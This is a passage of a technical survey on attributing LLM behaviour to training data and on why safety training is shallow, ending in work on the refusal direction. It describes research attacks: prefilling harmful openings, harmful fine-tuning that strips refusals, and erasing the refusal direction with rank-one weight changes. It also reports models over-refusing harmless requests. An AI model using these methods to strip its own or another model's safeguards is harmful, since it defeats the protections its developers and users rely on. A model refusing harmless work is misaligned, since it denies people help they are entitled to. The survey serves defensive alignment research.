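A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to compute, let alone invert. The best-known approximation for language models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*.

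EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. For the usual language-model loss, this is the same as the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly a small move in each direction changes the model's output distribution. It then keeps one block per layer and ignores interactions between layers. Each block is still enormous, but it has a useful structure. A layer's gradient is built from its inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ at its outputs, so EK-FAC approximates the block using separate averages for the two:

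$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the two small matrices hold about 34 million numbers in total, compared with 281 trillion in the full block. EK-FAC then keeps the directions this approximation identifies but remeasures the curvature along each one from real gradients.

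EK-FAC makes errors that more data cannot remove. It assumes that inputs and output gradients are uncorrelated, which may not hold, and it ignores interactions between layers, although layers do interact. It also covers only certain kinds of layer, which exclude normalisation layers, and it still needs the gradient of every training example that a researcher wants to score.

TracIn, a 2020 method by Pruthi and colleagues, drops curvature altogether. It uses snapshots $\theta_k$ of the model saved during training and adds up the plain inner products, weighted by the learning rate at the time:

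$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(\theta_k)$$

This method estimates an example's immediate effect at several points in training, but not how later steps amplify or undo that effect. Many evaluations include a simpler version called GradSim, which takes the inner product at a single snapshot.

Another way to save computation is to shorten the gradients. In LoGRA, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, multiply each layer's gradient matrix $G$ by a small matrix on either side, often a random one:

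$$\tilde G = P_{\text{out}}^\top\, G\, P_{\text{in}}$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 gradient can shrink to 32 by 32 this way. LoGRA applies the two projections to the layer's inputs and output gradients, so it never builds $G$. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a single unstructured projection to the same size. Researchers can save the projected gradients and reuse them for each new query. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion-token dataset, LoGRA processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC.

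The projection inevitably loses information. Choe and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because damping already does something similar. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$, so directions with little curvature contribute little. One version of LoGRA deliberately discards those directions. In the two-weight example, however, the low-curvature direction determined the answer. A damping of 1 would reduce its contribution to an eleventh and reverse the sign of the score.

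Even short gradients take up a lot of space when there are millions of them. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that loading them from disk took about 96% of LoGRA's query time. LoRIF therefore approximates each projected gradient matrix as the product of one column and one row. In the setting Reddy and colleagues used for their work on insecure code, this means storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. LoRIF also measures curvature only along the strongest directions in the training gradients and relies on damping for the rest.

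On a benchmark with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, these two changes cut the scoring time from 211 seconds to 7. Each stored gradient is less accurate, but Li and colleagues use some of the saved space for a larger projection, which in many of their tests more than makes up for the lost accuracy. They ran the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

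Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian in a different way. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add random noise to a trained model's weights while continuing to train it gently and pulling it back towards its original position. They record the losses on $z$ and $q$ at many points along the way. The influence score is the covariance of the two losses:

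$$\text{score}(z,q) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_z(\theta),\,\ell_q(\theta)\big)$$

If the losses rise and fall together, training on $z$ should help with $q$. In the two-weight example, the noise would move the second weight much more than the first, and the covariance would be negative, matching the corrected score. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their score is the ordinary damped influence function, and the other terms capture effects that a single Hessian does not.

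This method works with any architecture and has no compute-heavy preparation stage. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. But each sample requires running the model on every training example and query under study, so EK-FAC can take less compute when there are many queries. The results also depend on how well the noisy samples cover the region around the trained weights, and on settings that nobody yet knows how to choose reliably.

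### What the score means when training is unfinished

Developers usually stop training before a model reaches a minimum, so the model's influence scores can't have exactly the meaning defined in the derivation. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compares influence scores with the results of removing one example and retraining, and traces the mismatch to five sources.

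Three of the five sources of mismatch arise because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the example. Retraining from scratch may lead to a different solution from the one the original model found. Damping holds the weights close to where they were. And if the original training was unfinished, any further training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two sources are approximation errors, which come from treating the response as linear and computing the inverse Hessian inexactly. In experiments on image, regression and language tasks, the first three sources caused most of the mismatch.

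Bae and colleagues then wrote down a question that influence functions do approximate well, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained weights $\theta^s$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term makes the model worse on $z$. The score estimates what else would change if the model partly unlearned one example while its other predictions and its weights stayed as close as possible to where they were.

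The following correlations are for networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They compare the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted with the changes after retraining and with the solution to this new problem:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
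| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The networks are small and old, and the team removed only 20 examples, one at a time. But the contrast is large enough that we can't treat an influence score as a direct forecast of what happens when a developer deletes one example and retrains.

Randomness between training runs explains some of the weak agreement with retraining, because a single comparison mixes the effect of the missing example with chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how removing an example would change the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, which a score for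 the average effect would miss. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the long-run result of tracing an example's effect through every training step, even when the loss has many minima. This justifies using the formula for neural networks better than the original derivation does.

For fine-tuning, the score normally explains a change after it has happened, because it uses gradients at the fine-tuned weights. The same formula works at the starting weights, with curvature from the original training data, but then it estimates the effect of adding an example to that data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the original data out, so the weights can move in directions that the data would have held fixed.

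### Why influence can change sign during training

A training example that helps a query early in training can harm it later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants. Training on a dog then helps it with a sparrow, since both are animals. Later the network learns to separate mammals from birds, and training on the dog starts to make it worse at the sparrow.

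To check that the changes were real, the team retrained the network without the dog example and found that the effect over time had the same pattern as the influence scores. The team also removed examples for only short periods of training, which did the most damage at the stage where the scores had peaked.

Their explanation uses the covariance form of influence. Suppose a model is moving between two solutions, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within the solutions plus an extra term:

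$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{z,U}-\mu_{z,V})(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V})$$

Each $\mu$ is the average loss on one example under one solution. The extra term is largest halfway through the transition, when both probabilities are 0.5. It is positive if the new solution lowers both losses or raises both, and negative if it lowers one and raises the other. The covariance within each solution can also differ, so the sign may stay reversed after the transition.

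Lee and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in the influence between structural tokens, such as delimiters, in language models, and these changes coincided with known stages in the models' development. A score computed before such a change may have the wrong sign afterwards, so it may mispredict side effects that emerge late in fine-tuning.

### Testing the scores on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions can find training data that is known to matter. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained a model on the same corpus without the sentences containing that pattern. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the model trained on the filtered corpus got wrong. The removed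 sentences must have taught the model something it needed for those questions, so a good method should give those sentences high scores.

In the largest model, the success rate depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the success rate reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) did best on grammar, and GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three gradient methods.

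BM25, a keyword search that needs much less computation, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on one other pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also gave the influence methods an advantage they would lack in practice by subtracting each training sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, which requires knowing both answers. Influence on the right answer alone was not enough for two of the four patterns.

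A training sentence can help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of indirect evidence by retraining models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models of about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia from different starting weights. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

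Retraining without the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3 points. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result. Some of the largest drops were for phenomena that the original models had barely learned, so those figures are less informative.

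The evidence from fine-tuning is weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, 100 times, each time on a random half of the same 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. They predicted how the loss would vary between the resulting models by adding up the influence scores of the examples in each half. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for GradSim and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian figure was that method's best result from a wide search over settings.

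Correcting for curvature therefore added little here. The models trained for only one epoch at a low learning rate, which may have been too little training for curvature to change the outcome, as in the two-weight example. On a small image classifier, both EK-FAC and the Bayesian method clearly beat GradSim, although the scores varied a lot between random seeds.

### Changing an example's weight or changing its answer

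*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the control of safety behaviour. It studies abstention, a model's willingness to say that a question has no reliable answer, and uses EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For example, a refusal to provide a social security number for Alice from Wonderland scored as helpful, while a confident comparison of two obscure musical works scored as harmful.

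The team took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted it or doubled its weight. If the scores were right, deleting harmful examples or doubling helpful ones should have made the models abstain more often. The results were unstable, often no better than those for random examples and sometimes in the opposite direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent relationship between the size of the weight change and its effect.

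Rewriting the answers to the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were attempted responses. The effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. The same contrast between reweighting and rewriting appeared in a further test on safety refusals.

Rewriting an example's answer does not test the influence formula, because the new answer has a different gradient. The result still fits Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. If a model already predicts the original answer well, the error signal is small, and changing that answer's weight in training has little effect. An unexpected new answer produces a large error, which the kernel can carry to other prompts. A high score may therefore identify a prompt where a new answer would have a large effect, even if deleting the example would not.

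### When a high score predicts the effect of an intervention

Dai's team and Luo's team both removed about 2.5% of a training set, but only Dai's team got reliable results. Dai's models learned grammar from scratch, so the deleted sentences came from the only data they had ever seen. Luo's models were already pretrained and may have learned when to abstain before fine-tuning began. Dai's team also measured the outcome by comparing the probabilities of two fixed sentences, which is close to the quantity their scores predicted. Luo's team computed influence on the probability of fixed answers, but measured the outcome by counting how often the models abstained in text the models generated.

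The two studies also used the scores differently. Dai's team needed the ranking to pick out a large group of useful sentences, so errors on single sentences could cancel out. Luo's team tested both ends of the ranking, so the signs of the scores had to be right. However, Bae and colleagues found that another error, from treating the response as linear, rose sharply as they removed larger groups of examples.

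A high score is therefore most trustworthy when it is used to modestly reweight many examples at the same stage of training, and the outcome is the probability of a fixed text averaged over several runs. It is least trustworthy for predicting how a single deletion will change a fine-tuned model's free-form answers. Filtering unsafe data with gradient scores relies on predictions about deletion, so a developer needs to retrain on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

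## Why safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer

The first few words of an answer usually settle whether the rest is a refusal. An answer that begins "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal, and one that begins with step 1 of some instructions tends to continue with step 2. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training relies on this. The paper calls safety alignment shallow if the safety-trained model differs from the pretrained model it started from almost only over the first few output tokens. If this is right, fine-tuning can undo a refusal by changing the probabilities of a few tokens.

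### Where a safety-trained model differs from its base model

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and ran the same text through the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At each position $t$, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the KL divergence, which sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

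The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

A second experiment started from the base models, which have had no safety training. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal, let the model continue, and measured how often the result was harmful:

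| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the trained ones on this test. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

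The usual training methods don't push a model to change more than the first few words of its answer. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings, so it gets little practice recovering from them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens they succeeded 57.0% of the time.

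### Fine-tuning acts on the same tokens

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss and the gradient at each token position. Both were much larger over the first few tokens, where the model predicted a refusal but the training answer began to comply. Within six gradient steps, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the earliest positions.

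To find out whether these early changes caused the damage, the team designed a loss that restrains them:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the training token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. For example, when training has made a token 2.7 times as probable, the weight is 0.95 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1 but 0.24 if $\beta_t$ is 2. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

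The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs from a starting attack success rate of 1.5%, were:

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
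| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint applied only to training answers, such as summaries and database queries, yet it also preserved refusals on unrelated prompts. This suggests that changing how one kind of answer begins also changes how others begin. The result is good evidence that much of the damage comes from changes to the first five tokens, and it helps to justify later methods that select training data using gradients over the first ten. However, the evidence from benign datasets comes from only one model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same three datasets barely affected Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose attack success rate never rose above 2.9%, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent.

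### Why the gradient fades after the opening

These measurements are from models that are now several generations old, and they leave open why training would concentrate on the opening when the loss covers every token of a refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive an answer from the gradient. They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that once enough of an answer exists, the base model is almost certain how it continues. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ such that at every later position

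$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon$$

They assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the safety data.

Take the refusal "I cannot help with that." and suppose that a base model, given a harmful request, assigns its tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss | Error (1 − probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
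| cannot | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| help | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| with | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| that | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the logits are equally sensitive to the weights at every position, each token's gradient is roughly proportional in size to its error, and "I cannot" accounts for 84% of the total. Raising the probabilities of just those two tokens to 0.99 would increase the probability of the whole sentence from 0.07% to 65%, leaving little for further training to improve.

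The general proof begins with the softmax Jacobian $A_t$, the matrix that says how much the next-token probabilities change when the logits change. Lyu and colleagues show that near-certainty keeps it small, with $\|A_t\|^2 < 2\epsilon$ at every position after $t_c$. Their first proposition adds the assumption that the logits' sensitivity to the weights never exceeds a constant $C$. The sensitivity of the late predictions to the weights is then also small:

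$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

Their second proposition applies this to the training loss. For supervised training on refusals of up to $T$ tokens, all the late positions together contribute at most

$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the size of the gradient, and a similar limit holds for DPO. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the early positions dominate.

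Both propositions describe the base model before its first training step. The theorem extends them to $K$ steps of gradient descent by tracking how fast the late predictions can lose their near-certainty:

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + s_k\,C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}B\,s_k^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the length of step $k$, the learning rate times the size of the gradient, and $B$ bounds the curvature of the predicted probabilities. Each step changes the late predictions only slightly, so they are still nearly certain at the next step and their gradients stay small. With a small enough learning rate, the final model's late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of the base model's. If the base model is also nearly certain how a harmful answer continues, the same reasoning applies, and safety training would leave its predictions for that continuation almost unchanged, as the divergence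 measurements suggest.

### How far the theorem reaches

Real models are much less certain than the theorem requires. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption, since a sentence in ordinary language can usually continue in several ways. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit on $\|A_t\|$ is 1, and $\|A_t\|$ is always below 1, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. Long answers also weaken the argument, because hundreds of small gradients can add up, and one refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat ran to 325 tokens.

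Shallow alignment could also arise without near-certainty if the training tokens look like samples from the model's own predictions, because the errors then average out. For example, a base model may be unsure whether "help" or "assist" will follow "I cannot". If it gives each word a probability close to that word's frequency in the training data, it has almost nothing to learn on average. The proof does not cover this case.

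The theorem's condition on the learning rate is also severe. It requires

$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\tau}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient during training and $\alpha$ is at least $C/\sqrt2$. More steps demand a lower learning rate, so in effect the condition limits the total distance the weights can travel. Suppose the tolerance for late predictions is 0.01, and the early logits are no more sensitive to the weights than the late ones. Then the same condition prevents the probability of any early token from changing by more than 0.05. Safety training has to take a refusal's opening from improbable to almost certain, which is a far larger change. Lyu and colleagues assume that the early tokens are learned successfully and do not prove it. Their argument is a plausible account of where the gradient is largest, but not a proof about a full run of safety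 training.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

Safety training may also take a shortcut in teaching a model which prompts to refuse. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. It suggests that safety training teaches these models to react to superficial cues, such as the word "exploit" or the standard formatting around a chat message, before they learn to recognise harmful intent.

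Their explanation uses a linear model that they call heuristic. It predicts the response from the user's intent $C$ and a shortcut cue $S$:

$$\hat Y = \theta_C^\top C + \theta_S^\top S,\qquad \nabla_{\theta_C}L = e\,C$$

The error signal $e$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. Intent varies a lot between prompts, which makes its gradient noisy, while the cue is almost constant and quick to learn. If all the target responses are nearly identical refusals, the model can soon predict them from the cue alone. The error then falls to zero, and so does the gradient for intent. This effect is called gradient starvation. Maths answers vary too much to be predicted from the cue alone, so the error persists and the model has to learn more than the cue.

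In both accounts, training stops improving whatever is no longer needed to lower the loss, which is the later tokens of the answer for Lyu's team and the harder features of the prompt for Liu's team. The accounts are compatible, since a superficial cue in the prompt could determine the first token of a refusal. But in the linear model the cue is nearly the same in every prompt, so it describes a dataset made only of refusals. Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers would keep the error from vanishing.

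The experiments provide better evidence that models rely on cues than they do for why. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless counterpart to each that kept the same sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning for safety, a 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.67% of the harmful prompts but failed to help fully with 94.67% of the harmless ones. The team's own method adds harmless prompts containing sensitive words and trains the model to respond the same way when it cannot see the chat formatting. This cut the failures on harmless prompts to 32.67% and left resistance to harmful ones at 98.00%. The training signal shrank sharply as rewards approached their maximum, as gradient starvation would predict, but this always happens with GRPO, one of the algorithms they used, because its gradient is zero when every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward.

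### What ordinary refusals leave untouched

If predictable tokens produce small gradients, training on more refusals of the usual kind should do little for the later part of an answer. Refusals in unexpected places should do much more, because the model gives them a low probability and makes a large error. Lyu and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat further on the same harmful prompts and refusals, and varied only what came before the refusal. They then tested whether each copy would carry on from a harmful passage of 25 or 100 tokens:

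| Position of the refusal in training | Attack success, passage at the start (25 / 100 tokens) | Attack success, passage inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the answer | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| After a harmful opening | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| After a harmful passage inside a refusal | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

As predicted, ten epochs of training that included ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, but putting the same refusals in unexpected places protected it. Training on harmful openings helped less when the harmful passage came later in the answer, so a model can learn to recover at one point without fully learning to recover at others. The vulnerability also extends beyond the first few tokens, since a model that has begun to refuse can still go on to comply.

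The test was crude, because it counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A safe reply that used different phrases would count as a successful attack, which favours models trained to produce stock refusals. In Gemma-2-9b-it, training on harmful passages inside refusals protected best against such passages. When the harmful passage came at the start, this training did worse than training on harmful openings (attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against 7.1%, at 25 tokens).

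Qi and colleagues had earlier trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This made the model differ more from the base model at later token positions, and cut the success rate of attacks that start the answer with five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on benign data, though harmful data could still undo it. Before fine-tuning a model, it is therefore worth measuring how far into an answer its safety training reaches, because two models that refuse equally often may not be equally easy to damage.

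### Moving the decision to another part of the answer

Another approach is to let a short opening passage steer the rest of the answer, but to choose what that passage contains. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a brief assessment of the user's intent, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing the correct decision. Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, this raised the average rate of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The format alone, without the training, reached only 66.3% and 71.8% respectively. Refusals of harmless requests also rose on one test, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

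Ma and colleagues report that when the trained and untrained models both use the new format, the divergence between them is no longer concentrated in the first few tokens, but spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. However, they measured this on replies written by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. The peak falls where a decision would normally appear, but does not show that the models diverge on the decision itself.

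Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced the word REFUSE into the answer, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they forced COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed much safer than them. One trained Llama model was about as safe as when it made its own decision. So training had changed both the model's decision and how it wrote the reply. When they forced a refusal decision and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the models became less safe as the supplied text grew longer. In Llama the trained model stayed much safer than the untrained one, while in Qwen the two eventually converged.

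Results like these make it risky to describe safety training as a thin filter over an unchanged model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that finding refusal in a few components of a model does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. They also note that the early-token findings cover only the models and attacks that researchers have tested. Divergence by position also shows where a model's output changed, not how much computation produced the change. Whether the first token is "I" or "Sure" can depend on everything the model has computed about the request. Studying that computation means looking at the model's internal activations, where researchers have found a direction that controls refusal.

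## The refusal direction and how fine-tuning moves it

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. The list's contents for one token at one layer are called an activation, which has 4,096 entries in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers treat an activation as a point in space and have found directions in that space that control whether a model refuses. Tracking such a direction during fine-tuning shows what happens inside the model as refusal weakens, which an attack success rate does not show.

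### Computing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a set $H$ of 128 harmful instructions and a set $B$ of 128 harmless ones. They averaged the model's activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token position, just before the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate $r$ for every layer and position, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts and disturbed other behaviour least. Scaling $r$ to length one gives the refusal direction $\hat r$. The inner product $\hat r\cdot h(x)$, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends along this direction.

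The difference in averages may reflect topic or vocabulary, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in those ways too. To test whether the direction causes refusal, the team intervened on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the component along $\hat r$ made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

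The effect of erasing the direction depended on the model and its system prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B reached 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, while Qwen-7B stayed between 74% and 80% either way. Arditi and colleagues also showed that a rank-one change to each of a set of weight matrices has the same effect as erasing the direction. Even a rank-one LoRA can therefore make a change that removes refusal and leaves most other abilities intact, though this does not establish whether ordinary fine-tuning makes such a change.

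### Several directions behind one behaviour

Later work has found that one direction doesn't cover every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and random directions in a space this large would have one near zero, so the categories are related but clearly distinct.

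Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Correct refusals and refusals of harmless prompts rose together in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Some of this similarity may come from the strength of the intervention, since both rates were close to their maximum.

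Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues found a possible reason when they broke the activations of Gemma and Llama into simpler features. Many features were active in every kind of refusal, while a long tail of others appeared only in particular kinds.

Mistaken refusals also depend on the task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as translating a dangerous-sounding sentence or judging its sentiment. When the model wrongly refused, its activations stayed close to those from when it did the same task correctly, and the direction between the two differed from task to task. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer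 17. Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut correct refusals from 68% to 20% but reduced mistaken ones by less. A fine-tune could therefore change how often a model refuses to translate without changing how often it refuses a request for malware, and a single direction might track only one of these kinds of refusal.

Reasoning models complicate the measurement further, because they write out a chain of thought before answering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They shifted its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the written reasoning:

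| Activations shifted away from refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the shift | 94% |
| No | Rewritten during an earlier shift | 48% |

The original reasoning helped keep the refusal in place, and the rewritten reasoning undermined it even after the activations had returned to normal. In this model, then, a direction measured at the end of the prompt captures only part of what determines the answer. Yang and colleagues tested no other model and did not check which statements in the reasoning mattered.

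### Measuring drift

To find out what fine-tuning does to the direction, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, computed it again at several points during training and compared it with the original:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{r_{\text{before}}\cdot r_{\text{after}}}{\|r_{\text{before}}\|\,\|r_{\text{after}}\|}$$

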